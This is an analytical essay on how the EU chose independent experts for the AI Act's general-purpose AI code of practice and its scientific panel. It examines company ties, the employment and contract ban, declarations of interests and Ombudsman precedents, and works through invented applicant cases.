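The European Commission (2024) announced five chairs and eight vice-chairs on 30 September 2024, 36 days after applications closed. Its later account of the drafting also gives a total of 13. The working group on transparency and copyright had two co-chairs, one for each subject, and the other three groups had one chair each. The AI Office had planned to have one chair coordinate the whole text but never did.

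| Main position at appointment | Number | Chairs and vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| University, including fellows and doctoral candidates | 9 | Yoshua Bengio, Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard, Alexander Peukert, Nitarshan Rajkumar, Anka Reuel, Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake, Marta Ziosi |
| Non-profit research or policy organisation | 2 | Nuria Oliver, Daniel Privitera |
| Independent designer | 1 | Alexander Zacherl |
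| No main employer in the Commission's biography | 1 | Markus Anderljung |

Anderljung's biography lists an adjunct fellowship at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and earlier posts at the research organisation GovAI, the British Cabinet Office and the consultancy EY.

None of the 13 biographies lists a current job with a provider. Seven of the nine university experts worked or studied outside the EU, three of them at Stanford. The AI Office evidently made considerable use of its freedom to recruit abroad.

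### Ties that the test left alone

The call set no limit on past employment. A ban on anyone who had ever worked for a provider would have excluded Zacherl, whom the AI Office made a vice-chair of the group on risk assessment. His experience fitted the group's work, which included the evaluation of models, unusually well. He had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, on simulated environments for training several AI agents together. He then helped build the team that tests autonomous systems at the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute).

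His biography is the only one that names a past job at a company building general-purpose AI. Oliver's mentions 25 years of research across academia, industry and NGOs, and Rajkumar's mentions software engineering at San Francisco startups, but neither names the companies. A biography also would not normally show whether someone had kept shares from an old job. That information belongs in a declaration of interests, and the Commission's announcement included none.

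University funding is harder to deal with. The call asked candidates about their own interests, but a company's gift may go to a whole department or pay for computers that a researcher shares with many colleagues. The researcher could argue that she has nothing to declare, and an official could argue that she has an indirect interest. With nine of the 13 experts at universities, and given Abdalla and Abdalla's findings on how common company money is among AI faculty, the call probably should have addressed this question. It probably should also have addressed philanthropic grants, which critics such as Bak-Coleman regard as a conflict when the donor has invested in AI companies. The biographies don't list company or philanthropic grants, so readers can't tell from them whether any of the 13 had one.

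The experts also had professional ties to one another. Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, the institute that Bengio founded, and had co-founded the UK institute where Zacherl built a team. Bengio, Rajkumar and Privitera led the group on technical risk mitigation together. Privitera was lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety, and Oliver sat on its advisory panel. Such ties are hard to avoid in a small field and don't suggest that anyone acted improperly, but they may have narrowed the range of views among the drafters.

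The call imposed no waiting period before a chair or vice-chair could work for a provider. A long one would have been a burden for volunteers, especially the younger ones. Of the eight vice-chairs, Rajkumar and Reuel were doctoral candidates and Ziosi was a postdoctoral researcher, so all three would probably need new jobs soon. Most new AI PhDs in North America go to work for companies, and a role that ruled out those jobs for a year or two would have attracted fewer people like them. But without a waiting period, drafters could hope for a job at a company whose obligations they were writing. Zacherl, at least, was still working independently after the drafting ended, according to *Individual Signatories*, a list of supporters of international red lines for AI.

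The chairs and vice-chairs accepted one lasting restriction, a signed confidentiality declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval. This gives companies some protection if a former chair joins a competitor, but a chair who came under improper pressure from a company would also need permission to describe it in public.

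### What companies could do instead

Company employees could not chair a working group, because the AI Office reserved that role for academics and other independent experts. Their employers could join the plenary, the assembly of all participants, which began with nearly 1,000 members. Like the other members, these companies could comment during working group meetings or in writing within the following two weeks.

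Providers also had separate workshops with the chairs in each drafting round. The first took place on 23 October 2024, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, about three weeks before the first draft came out. The AI Office promised to share minutes with all participants, but Zenner and Kutterer still expected these extra meetings to let companies dominate the process. By March 2025 the chairs planned additional workshops for civil society and for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

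The chairs had good reason to listen closely to providers, who know their models best, would have to carry out the commitments, and were free not to sign. The arrangement gave the chairs access to providers' knowledge without letting a company write its own rules. The chairs didn't need the participants' consent, and they adopted some provisions that many participants opposed.

But a chair who hears a company's objections in a workshop has to know whether to believe them. Suppose a provider claims that a proposed safety test would delay every release by three months. Someone who has built such tests can ask which step takes so long and whether it could run alongside training. A chair without that experience might weaken the commitment because the company sounded sure of itself.

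The call's criteria for chairs, including independence, did not apply to contractors the AI Office could hire for administrative work, such as consolidating participants' comments. In June 2025 two campaign groups, LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, planned to complain to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They alleged conflicts of interest in the drafting process, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), but that allegation is not evidence against any of the 13 experts.

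### Speed and outside scrutiny

The light test suited the timetable. The AI Office announced the names two months after opening the call, whereas applicants to the scientific panel waited more than eight months after their deadline. Investigating every candidate's grants and former employers in detail would have taken time that the drafters needed. Even without such an investigation, they finished more than two months late, on 10 July 2025.

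The AI Office was in a weak position to demand that the 13 experts sell investments or turn down future jobs, because they were already working without pay and people with that much specialist knowledge could have earned a great deal elsewhere. They worked through more than 1,600 written submissions and feedback from 40 workshops, and the text grew from 36 pages to 66 in the five weeks between the first and second drafts.

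Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, gave the vice-chairs much of the credit for the code's adoption, citing their practical knowledge of the field and their long hours. He followed the AI Act closely from inside the Parliament, so his opinion deserves some weight, but he offers no evidence beyond his own observation. Twenty-six companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and they had other reasons to do so. The Commission promised signatories a simpler way to demonstrate compliance and, for the first year, leniency if they had not yet carried out every commitment. Workable drafting probably helped too, though it is difficult to say how much. Signatures are in any case a poor measure of independence, since companies would also have signed a code that asked very little of them.

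The drawback was that outsiders had less information about the drafters' interests. Someone who suspected that a commitment favoured a particular company could read the drafters' biographies in the Commission's announcement, but could not check there for shares, grants or consultancy work. This is bad for the drafters too, because a chair with nothing to hide can answer such a suspicion much more easily if her declaration is already public.

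The AI Office could have avoided much of this without tightening the test. It had required every candidate to submit a declaration, so publishing 13 of them alongside the biographies would have taken little time and excluded nobody. Some candidates might have disliked the publicity, but the AI Office had warned them in its call that their declarations could be published.

### The later code on AI-generated content

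The Commission chose the chairs in much the same way for its next code under the AI Act, which covers marking and labelling AI-generated content. The AI Office again appointed the chairs and vice-chairs, and applications closed on 9 October 2025, according to the European Commission (2025). The names were public by 5 November. This time there were six, split between two working groups, and the Commission describes them as independent. All six appear on the title page of the finished *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann et al., 2026).

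The AI Office matched the chairs' backgrounds to the subject. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Experts named to lead EU generative AI code of practice* that the group on technical labelling had leaders from technology, while the group on deepfakes had specialists in media studies and law. Independent experts are probably easier to find for this work. A university researcher can study whether a watermark survives cropping with tools and pictures that anyone can get, but would usually need the developer's permission to study how an unreleased model behaves when it tries to escape a test environment.

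## Whom the scientific panel's ban on company ties excludes

The code chairs had faced a loose test of their interests. For the scientific panel, the Commission banned particular ties. A member may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one. This clearly excludes most people at OpenAI or Google. But the requirement exists in three official versions, and some real cases depend on which one applies. The strictest version would exclude nearly everyone if officials applied it literally.

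### Three versions of one requirement

Article 68(2) of the AI Act requires panel members to demonstrate "independence from any provider of AI systems or general-purpose AI models". It does not define independence and leaves the details to the Commission.

The Commission first proposed a broad ban. It published a draft regulation on 18 October 2024 and took comments until 15 November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*. The draft barred members from having "financial or other interests" in a provider and made "absence of conflict of interest" a condition of selection. In its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024), the ICCL welcomed both phrases but wanted the regulation to state that a conflict in a candidate's declaration made her ineligible. It also objected to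 a recital (one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) under which officials would consider "possible conflicts of interests" when they assigned tasks, reasoning that there would be none to consider if the panel had no conflicted members.

That reasoning does not account for conflicts that arise later or only for one task. A member with no ties when appointed may later marry an Anthropic employee. A researcher who designed a safety benchmark has a conflict only when the AI Office asks the panel to assess that benchmark. The ICCL's earlier letter quoted David Michaels, who ran the American workplace safety agency, as saying that conflicts of interest can only be eliminated, never managed. But the AI Act requires the AI Office to manage potential conflicts as well as prevent them, as artificialintelligenceact.eu notes, so the legislators evidently expected some.

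The final regulation of March 2025 moved away from the ICCL's position. In Article 10(2), the European Commission banned only two ties. During the term of office, a member may be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with a provider, and the sentence ends with the qualifier "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". The Commission dropped the ban on financial interests and the requirement that candidates be free of conflicts to be selected, but kept the recital that the ICCL disliked. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), a legal publisher's summary, describes the change as a narrowing and notes that the new wording does not expressly treat work for think tanks or copyright holders as a problem. The recitals give no reason for the change.

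Three months later, the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) again omitted the qualifier. A candidate could not be an employee of a provider or in a contractual relationship with one, whether or not the tie could affect her independence. The call's ban also applied from the moment of application, while the regulation's ban covers the term of office.

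The earlier start matters to anyone thinking of leaving a company. Under the regulation alone, a Google researcher could have applied in September 2025, won a place, and resigned before the panel started work in June 2026. Under the call, she would have had to resign before applying, giving up her salary for a part-time role that pays members only for some tasks, and then wait more than eight months to learn whether she had got it. Few people can afford to do that, so in practice the call shut out many people who would have left a company to advise the regulator, as well as current employees, even though these people probably have the freshest knowledge.

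Excluding candidates with company ties put very little distance between experts and companies, because the call required no waiting period. A candidate could have resigned on 13 September and applied the next day. The benefit was mainly administrative, since officials could judge each candidate on her present situation without relying on a promise to resign.

It is unclear whether the regulation or the call for applications would prevail if they conflicted. A rejected applicant could argue that the Commission can't use a call to drop a qualifier from its own regulation. The Commission could answer that Article 3 of the regulation requires it to appoint experts on the basis of criteria "stipulated in that call", so it may ask for more than the minimum. If the Commission is right, the result is a little odd. It could reject an applicant over a contract too trivial to justify dismissing her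 if she were already a member, because its power to dismiss members rests on the regulation, which has the qualifier.

### How much the ban covers if read literally

Anyone who opens a ChatGPT account accepts OpenAI's terms of use and so makes a contract with a provider. Under the regulation, officials can reply that an ordinary subscription could not affect anyone's independence, but the wording of the call did not allow that reply. It is hard to imagine an expert in evaluating general-purpose AI who has never accepted a chatbot's terms, and such a person would be of little use to the AI Office.

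The LexisNexis summary describes the requirement as independence from providers of general-purpose AI models, but the regulation and the call also cover providers of AI systems, a far larger group. An engineer at a three-person company that sells software for reading X-rays works for a provider, even though her employer may have no stake in whether OpenAI contained its models properly. SpringLex's *Article 68 Scientific panel of independent experts* reproduces the Act's definition of a provider, which includes natural persons. A doctoral student who puts a free AI app online under her own name may be a provider herself.

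Universities can be providers too. If a university builds a chatbot to answer applicants' questions and runs it under its own name, it seems to meet the definition, and all its professors then work for a provider. The Act's research exemption might cover a tool that scientists built only for their experiments, but this chatbot is not used for research. Even the Commission would be a provider if it put its own AI translation tool into service, and the panel's rapporteurs, whom the Commission pays, would then have a contractual relationship with a provider.

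According to the European Commission, most of the 60 members it appointed work in academia, so it clearly does not read the ban this way. The regulation can be read to allow these appointments, depending on what the qualifier "which could affect" limits. The qualifier follows both banned ties, employment and contracts. If it limits both, an official can say that a professor's job at a university with an admissions chatbot has no bearing on her view of OpenAI. If it limits only the contracts, her employment excludes her under the regulation as well as the call. The first reading gives much more sensible results and is probably right, but the sentence is badly built and a lawyer could argue for either.

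The EU's rules on assessing medicines and other health technologies, published in the EUR-Lex database, use a similar formula more usefully. They apply the words "which could affect their independence or impartiality" to "financial or other interests" in the industry, so officials consider every kind of interest and disregard the harmless ones. The panel's regulation applies its formula to only two kinds of tie, and the call makes no exception for harmless ties.

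The AI Office cannot have applied the call literally, so its officials must have drawn a line somewhere between a chatbot subscription and a consultancy. Applicants could not tell from the call where that line was. Such a vague ban can deter the candidates who take rules most seriously. A researcher with free credits from a provider might have read "contractual relationship", concluded that she was ineligible and stayed away, while a less cautious colleague with the same credits applied.

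### Eight invented candidates

The table applies both texts to eight imaginary people. Each applied in September 2025, and each still has the tie today.

| Candidate | Regulation | Call, read literally | Words that decide the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher at Google DeepMind | Barred | Barred | "employee" |
| An Anthropic engineer on two years' unpaid leave | Barred | Barred | "employee": leave normally suspends the work and the pay but does not end the contract |
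| A former OpenAI engineer with €2 million in OpenAI shares | Not barred, unless an agreement with OpenAI still binds her | Not barred, with the same exception | "employee" covers only a current job, and neither version of the ban mentions shares (the call asks about them only in its declaration form) |
| A professor whose laboratory has a Microsoft grant | Unclear | Unclear | "in a contractual relationship": she may have signed the grant agreement, or only her university may have |
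| A freelancer whom Anthropic pays €20,000 a year to attack its models and find weaknesses (red-teaming) | Barred | Barred | "contractual relationship" |
| A lecturer who tests models with free research access from OpenAI | Unclear | Barred | "which could affect", which appears only in the regulation |
| An employee of a safety group that sells evaluations to Google | Unclear | Unclear | "the expert" (in the call, "the candidate"): the group has the contract and she does not |
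| A researcher with a grant from a foundation that owns Anthropic shares | Not barred | Not barred | "provider": owning shares in a developer does not make the foundation one |

The ban rightly excludes an engineer on leave from Anthropic, even if she feels that she has left. A rapporteur who is due back at the company in 2028 has an obvious reason to be gentle with it.

Her former colleague with the shares has a far larger financial interest than the freelancer, but the ban does not exclude her. Any difficulty she faces would come from agreements she signed with the company. People who leave AI companies often remain bound by confidentiality agreements, and a few, such as Beth Barnes of METR, signed promises not to disparage the company. Under the regulation, an official could reasonably find that a duty never to criticise OpenAI affects a person's independence, while a duty to protect its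 trade secrets does not. Read literally, the call treats both as grounds for exclusion because both are contracts with a provider. That reading would have excluded a great many former employees, yet the European Commission listed industry among the panel's fields of experience when it announced the appointments.

The professor's eligibility depends on whether the company made the grant agreement with her or with her university. Companies often make such agreements with the university, which then employs the researchers. On a narrow reading, she would remain eligible after a €1 million grant through the university, but a €1,000 lecture fee paid directly to her would exclude her. The regulation's qualifier could prevent her exclusion over the lecture fee. Neither text clearly covers the grant.

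The lecturer with free access is harder to judge than someone with an ordinary subscription. If any academic can get the same access by filling in a form, OpenAI has little influence over her, but if the company chose her personally and her next three papers depend on the access, she could lose a lot by annoying it. Officials would have to ask how she got the access and how easily she could do without it, which the regulation at least allows them to do.

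Neither text excludes the last candidate, however much of her salary the foundation pays. Actual panel members receive philanthropic money too. FAR.AI announced in *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (2025) that its chief executive had won a fellowship from Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropic organisation of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Gleave is a member of the scientific panel, but the ban does not cover his fellowship because it does not come from a provider. The announcement came in November 2025, after the application deadline but before the appointments. The regulation requires candidates to update their declarations before appointment to reflect such changes.

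A grant from the OpenAI Foundation would come closer to being a banned tie, since the foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI. But the foundation is a separate body, and an official who wanted to exclude its grantees would have to show that the foundation itself develops AI or has AI developed for it.

The EU's ban does not cover ties to donors, but these could still attract press coverage. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a United Nations AI panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. If journalists found similar ties on the EU's panel, the Commission would need a better defence than that its rules allow them.

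### When the employer has the contract

Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave, both members of the panel, are real counterparts of the seventh candidate. Hobbhahn heads Apollo Research and Gleave heads FAR.AI, and both groups test advanced models.

According to AI Frontiers' author profile *Adam Gleave*, FAR.AI tests models before release for developers including OpenAI. It also tests released models for governments and the EU AI Office, so it works for both the regulator and a company the regulator supervises. Gleave also sits on METR's board. His CV lists two research internships at DeepMind, in 2019 and 2021, which the ban does not cover because they are over. Apollo Research favours paying evaluators, but this statement of principle does not show that either man has a personal contract with a provider. The Commission publishes the biographies and declarations of all 60 members in one document.

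A group that refuses money from AI providers can still have contracts with them. A provider is unlikely to share an unreleased model without some agreement, at least on confidentiality, and METR tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude under such agreements.

The ban's wording suggests that staff of these groups can serve. Article 10(2) bars "the expert" from being in a contractual relationship with a provider, and an agreement between FAR.AI and OpenAI does not make Gleave a party to it. The declaration form in the call supports this reading. It covers support that the candidate "or the research entity to which you belong" has received from an organisation with an interest in the panel's field. The Commission therefore knew how to refer to an employer's ties, but did so only in the form and not in the ban. A wider reading would also exclude far too many people, including almost every professor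 in Europe, because universities buy email, cloud storage and chatbot licences from Microsoft and Google.

There are also arguments for the wider reading. Both the Act and the regulation begin with a general requirement that members be independent from any provider, and one can read the ban on jobs and contracts as a minimum. If a testing group earns 60% of its income from one developer and would have to dismiss half its staff if that developer left, the head of the group depends on the company far more than a freelancer who once earned €500 from it. The narrow reading is also easy to exploit. A consultant could set up a company, have it sign her contracts with Google, and truthfully say that she has none. The declaration form covers this case by treating a person's own business or consultancy as an entity whose ties she must declare, but the ban has no matching provision.

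The narrow reading is probably the better legal interpretation. It fits the wording, and the appointments suggest that the AI Office follows it or something close to it. But under this reading, the ban doesn't cover what may be the strongest company tie on the panel, so officials have to deal with that tie through declarations and recusal.

Panel members have already contributed questions to the formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission did not name them, and nothing suggests that anyone with a conflict took part. But a member whose group tests OpenAI's models before release would be unusually good at writing such questions, and her group could lose work if the answers led to a fine. Her confidentiality agreement might also stop her from explaining why a question mattered. Article 68(4) of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, forbids members to seek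 or take instructions from anyone. That protects her if her employer tells her to go easy on a client, but it helps less if she runs the group herself and already knows what the client would like.

The AI Office also wants independence from the outside evaluators that providers of the riskiest models may bring in under the code, but it has been working on a graded test for them. At a workshop on 15 July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposal to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence, and participants suggested clearer criteria for scoring the financial and management parts.

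A score suits organisations better than a ban does, because dependence on a client is a matter of degree. A group that gets 60% of its income from a provider depends on it far more than one that gets 2%. But the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) stated that the workshop was not meant to cover the independence requirements for the scientific panel. In principle, the AI Office could give a testing group a poor score for independence while the group's head advises the Office as an independent expert. The law allows this because the two tests serve different purposes, but the Commission would find it awkward to explain publicly.

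### What a bright line is good for

A ban on employees is what lawyers call a bright-line rule, meaning that officials can apply it without weighing the circumstances. An official can check compliance in a few minutes, which helps when there are 60 places to fill. Researchers can work out in advance whether they would have to give up a consultancy. Officials must also treat a famous professor the same as an unknown postdoctoral researcher.

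The panel's national quotas make it more valuable to have a fixed rule that leaves officials no discretion over company ties. The Commission has to appoint at least one national of each EU country, and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if a qualified person applies. If the only strong candidate from a small country had a consultancy with Microsoft, an official who could weigh the circumstances would be tempted to find the consultancy harmless.

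The ban ignores how much a tie matters. It excludes a security researcher with a €400 contract to report flaws to a provider, but not a former engineer with €2 million in that provider's shares. The ban is only a first filter, though. Candidates must also declare large investments, and Commission officials can then reject or restrict candidates who hold them, so the ban's failure to exclude the engineer need not do any harm.

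A later check can correct the mistake of letting someone through, but it can't help someone, such as the security researcher, whom the ban has already excluded or who read the call and didn't apply. The ban should therefore cover only ties that would almost always disqualify someone, such as current employment with a company that makes general-purpose AI or substantial paid work for one. It should not cover a subscription, a free research account or a job at a university with its own chatbot. The Commission should leave doubtful ties to the declaration.

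As written, the ban also lacks much of the certainty that would justify a bright-line rule. Officials can decide quickly about the Google DeepMind researcher, but they have to use their judgement about the professor, the lecturer and the tester, even though the wording implies that they don't.

Better drafting would solve part of this. The Commission could restore the qualifier, exempt standard terms that any customer can accept, and state whether an employer's contract counts and, if so, above what share of the employer's income. It could also let company employees apply if they agree to resign before taking up their seats. The next general call for applicants would be a natural time to make these changes, since the current members' terms run until mid-2028. The ICCL would probably object that the changes would leave officials with even more conflicts to manage. They would, and whether that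 is acceptable depends on how well officials read the declarations.

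## Reading a declaration of interests and deciding what to do

Officials rely mainly on a declaration of interests to learn about company ties that the ban doesn't cover. Every applicant to the scientific panel had to answer its eight questions and give details for every yes. If the details are missing, the European Commission rejects the application. It publishes the declarations of the people it appoints, so a journalist or a company's lawyer can later read them too.

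### The eight questions

| Question | Period | Does it cover companies? | Does it cover non-profits and public bodies? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Paid work, consultancy and legal representation | Past five years | Yes | Unclear |
| 1. Unpaid posts | Past five years | Yes | Yes |
| 2. A part in internal decisions, or in a scientific advisory body with voting rights | Past five years | Yes | Yes |
| 3. Research support, in money or in kind | Past five years | Yes | Yes |
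| 4. Investments above €10,000, or with at least 5% of the votes | Current | Yes | No |
| 5. Patents, copyrights and similar rights that the panel's work might affect | Current | Applicant's own rights only | Applicant's own rights only |
| 6. Expert opinions in regulatory, legislative or court proceedings, and posts defending an interest or opinion | Past five years | Yes | Yes |
| 7. Interests of close family | No limit | Yes | Yes |
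| 8. Anything else that could seem to undermine independence | No limit | Yes | Yes |

Someone who applied in September 2025 had to declare jobs held since September 2020. Of Adam Gleave's two internships at DeepMind, only the one in 2021 falls within that period. Shares have no such cut-off. Someone who left Google in 2015 need not declare the job but must declare her Google stock if she still owns enough of it.

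"Enough" means more than €10,000 in one company or at least 5% of the votes. The voting test covers people like founders, who may have a real say in how a company is run even if their shares are worth little. A 5% stake in a start-up worth €50,000, for example, is worth only €2,500. The €10,000 limit applies to each company separately, so an applicant with €9,000 in each of four AI companies can truthfully answer no while owning €36,000 of their shares.

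Question 3 is much broader than the ban because it also covers support for an applicant's institution. A professor whose laboratory has a Microsoft grant must declare it, whoever signed the agreement. A lecturer who tests models using free access from OpenAI must declare that access too, because the question includes non-monetary support.

A yes to question 6 is often just a sign of experience. Four panel members (Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) helped to write the code, which arguably counts as giving expert advice to a public body in a regulatory process.

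Close family means a spouse or registered partner, children (including a partner's children) and parents. The definition excludes siblings and unregistered partners. Applicants only have to declare family interests they know about, and they must warn their relatives that the Commission may publish those interests.

### Company money and philanthropic money

The form distinguishes between a "legal entity" and a "body". A legal entity is a company, industry association, consultancy, research institution or other enterprise that gets a significant part of its funding from commercial sources. A body is a governmental, international or non-profit organisation. Google is therefore a legal entity, but a charitable foundation is a body even if its whole endowment consists of Google shares.

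Researchers declare grants from companies and foundations in the same way. A researcher with €50,000 from Google and €50,000 from a foundation enters both under question 3, giving the activity, the period, the funder's name and a description. Because the form treats both alike, officials have to decide for themselves whether philanthropic money biases advice.

The distinction does matter for paid work, probably by accident. Question 1 covers employment by a "natural or legal entity" and unpaid posts in a "legal entity or other body". On a literal reading, an applicant must declare an unpaid seat on a safety group's board but not a salaried job at the same group. Most people would list the job anyway, and it would appear in the CV that the Commission also publishes. Still, a very literal applicant could leave a salary from a grant-funded non-profit, the most common philanthropic tie, out of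 question 1.

### From a declared interest to a decision

The guidance that comes with the form tells applicants that a declared interest is not necessarily a conflict of interest. Officials review the answers and decide whether a conflict exists. The AI Office also checks public information, such as an applicant's publications.

If the officials find no conflict, they can appoint the applicant. If they find one, they must either refuse her and tell her the result of their assessment, or appoint her with restrictions. They can exclude her from certain meetings, discussions or votes, stop her from drafting opinions, or combine these measures. A member who knows how a company builds its test environments could explain them to the panel and leave the drafting and voting to others.

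The call doesn't explain how to tell a conflict from a harmless interest, so officials have to turn to the European Commission's general rules for its expert groups, the *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation* (2016). The panel's form copies the standard form in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Decision of 30.5.2016* (2016) almost word for word, and the panel's guidance still refers in one place to "the expert group or sub-group in question".

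According to internal guidelines accompanying the European Commission's *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, the general rules also apply to advisory bodies EU legislators create, on any point the founding law leaves open. The panel seems to be such a body, since the AI Act provides for it. If so, officials must consider the nature, type and size of an interest, and how far it could reasonably be expected to influence the expert's advice. They may disregard an interest that is unlikely to compromise the expert or appear to do so. They may ask an applicant for more information before they exclude or restrict her. A head of unit or someone more senior must decide and record the reasons.

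These instructions are sensible, but they require officials to consider the size of an interest, and the form has no question about the amount. An applicant may volunteer it in the description, or officials may ask for it.

The general rules also let officials openly appoint an expert with a conflict of interest as the representative of a group of stakeholders, an option the panel's guidance leaves out. The panel has no stakeholder representatives, so the natural place for such an expert is the Advisory Forum, which cannot vote on a qualified alert.

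### What the Ombudsman found

In a 2017 decision, the European Ombudsman welcomed the 2016 rules and called the reformed system more robust and transparent. The Ombudsman also noted the system's new policy on conflicts of interest, which the Commission failed to follow a few years later.

In October 2019 the European Commission announced the High Level Forum on Capital Markets Union, an expert group on making it easier to invest across EU borders. Twelve members were supposed to be independent, and 16 openly represented interests. Officials had scored each applicant for an independent seat from zero to ten, with zero for circumstances that could give rise to a conflict of interest. Five of the 12 successful applicants had scored zero, according to the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation in case 1777/2020/KR on how the European Commission handled concerns* (May 2021).

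The Commission did not reject the five, restrict what they could do, or reappoint them as representatives. It pointed to safeguards that applied to the whole group: the chairs were impartial, decisions needed consensus, and observers from EU institutions attended. The Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, was unconvinced. She reasoned that a few independent experts find it hard to be heard among a large majority with shared interests, even when everyone has to agree. The observers were not allowed to help write the recommendations.

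She counted seven members as truly independent and 21 as not, and made two findings of maladministration. The Commission had not followed its own rules on conflicts of interest, so the group's real balance was far from the one the Commission had announced.

That reasoning matters for a panel of 60, where officials could easily think that one conflicted member will make no difference. O'Reilly objected to this kind of general reassurance, and the rules require officials to deal with each person's conflict separately.

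The Commission has around 660 expert groups, so one case can't show how often such failures happen. In a similar dispute, someone complained that an expert invited to an event had submitted an incomplete declaration and that officials had not checked it for conflicts. The European Ombudsman found the Commission's assessment reasonable.

A more practical problem is that declarations do not stay public. The capital markets group published its final report on 10 June 2020, and the Commission then took its members' declarations offline to protect personal data. The member of the European Parliament who brought the complaint learned of the recommendations after that, so she had to research the members' interests herself. O'Reilly suggested keeping declarations public for as long as legislators were considering proposals based on a group's advice.

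The Commission's general practice was still the same when it replied to a later inquiry. After a group closes, the Commission keeps the group's other documents on its public register for five years, but not the declarations. The inquiry focused on transparency and ended in February 2025 with the European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups*, which recommended that the Commission publish its internal guidelines.

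The panel has the same weakness. The Commission has committed to publishing an expert's declaration only while the expert is a member, and its privacy statement limits storage of applicants' data to the panel's term of office. Suppose the panel issues an alert in April 2028 and the provider is still fighting the consequences in court in 2030. If the rapporteur left when her term ended, her declaration might no longer be available to anyone checking whether she had a conflict of interest.

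### Two invented applicants

#### A former employee with shares

Suppose an engineer left Anthropic in March 2024 and applied to the panel in September 2025. She declares the job under question 1 whatever shares she holds. If she has €8,000 of Anthropic shares, she can answer no to question 4, and the shares appear on the form only if she mentions them under question 8. If she has €400,000, she must answer yes and name the company. She does not have to state the value, so a reader of her published declaration could not tell whether she owned €400,000 of shares or €11,000.

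Officials should find out the size of her holding. If the panel's advice led to a measure that reduced Anthropic's value by 5%, she would lose €400 on the smaller holding and €20,000 on the larger. The general rules of 2016 allow paid experts at most €450 a day. At that rate, the smaller loss is less than a day's pay and the larger is about 44 days' pay.

If her shares were worth €8,000, officials could reasonably ignore them and appoint her. Her old job would be a better reason to worry. She left it only 18 months before applying, and as rapporteur on Anthropic she might have to judge work that she or her friends had done. Keeping her out of that role for a year or two would resolve this with little downside, and she could still work on other companies.

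With €400,000, she should stay out of everything that concerns Anthropic. She should probably stay out of cases about OpenAI too, since a penalty for OpenAI could help Anthropic, its main rival. Even general questions are a problem, because advice on how to measure training compute, for example, may decide which duties Anthropic has. Officials might well conclude that this leaves her so little work that someone else should have the seat.

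She could solve most of this by selling her shares. Neither the panel's guidance nor the general rules list a sale among the measures officials can take, but she could still offer one. A holder of shares in an unlisted company may have to wait until the company arranges a sale, as Anthropic did in February 2026. If she sold before her appointment and updated her form, her answer to question 4 would change to no, and her published declaration would not show that she had ever owned the shares.

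The small holding also needs watching. It will pass €10,000 if the shares rise by 25%, which can happen in a single funding round. She would then have to update her declaration, even if she had bought no more shares.

#### A researcher whose institute depends on one foundation

The second applicant works at a non-profit research institute with 40 staff and an annual budget of €5 million. One foundation provides €3 million of that, or 60%. She declares the foundation under question 3 because it supports the research entity she belongs to. Someone at a university that gets 0.1% of its budget from the same foundation would make almost the same entry.

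The institute depends heavily on the foundation for its funding. If the foundation withdrew its 60 per cent share and the institute cut all its costs equally, 24 of the 40 jobs would go. But this dependence creates a conflict only when the foundation has something to gain or lose from the advice. If the foundation's wealth is in farmland and the AI Office wants a benchmark for cyber risk, officials have no reason to restrict her. She may share the foundation's opinions about AI, but that is for whoever chooses the panel's members to consider.

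Now suppose the foundation owns €200 million of Anthropic shares. A 5% fall in their price would cost it €10 million, more than three years of its grants to the institute. The researcher would lose none of that money herself, and the foundation may never have interfered in anyone's work. But she would know that it pays for most of her colleagues, and OpenAI's lawyers would raise the shareholding if she led a case against their client.

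A proportionate response would be to appoint her but not let her serve as rapporteur or contributor on work about Anthropic or its close rivals. She could still join the discussion, where 59 other people can disagree with her. Excluding her from votes as well would be harder to justify, because her own income is many steps removed from Anthropic's share price. If several panel members have the same funder, excluding all of them would also leave the panel with fewer voters.

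Her form can be complete without either of the facts that decide the case, so officials would have to ask her for the 60% figure and the foundation for the €200 million figure.

### Changes, new tasks and dismissal

The European Commission's panel regulation requires experts to update their declarations before appointment and whenever their circumstances change. The form also covers "upcoming activities", so a member who has agreed to start a consultancy next month should report it now. The Ombudsman once suggested annual declarations for individual experts, according to EU Reporter. The general rules instead have the chair give a reminder at the first meeting of each calendar year. The panel's regulation doesn't mention a reminder, but the panel's chair could easily give one in January 2027.

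Officials have to consider conflicts again each time they assign a task. Under Article 7, the Commission consults the panel's chair and then picks members by expertise, availability and other factors, including possible conflicts. Before picking them, it asks the members, who can express interest. This second check catches conflicts that nobody could have foreseen at appointment. For example, the four members who helped write the code have no conflict when the panel discusses biological weapons, but they would have one if the AI Office asked whether the code's safety commitments work, because they would be judging their own text.

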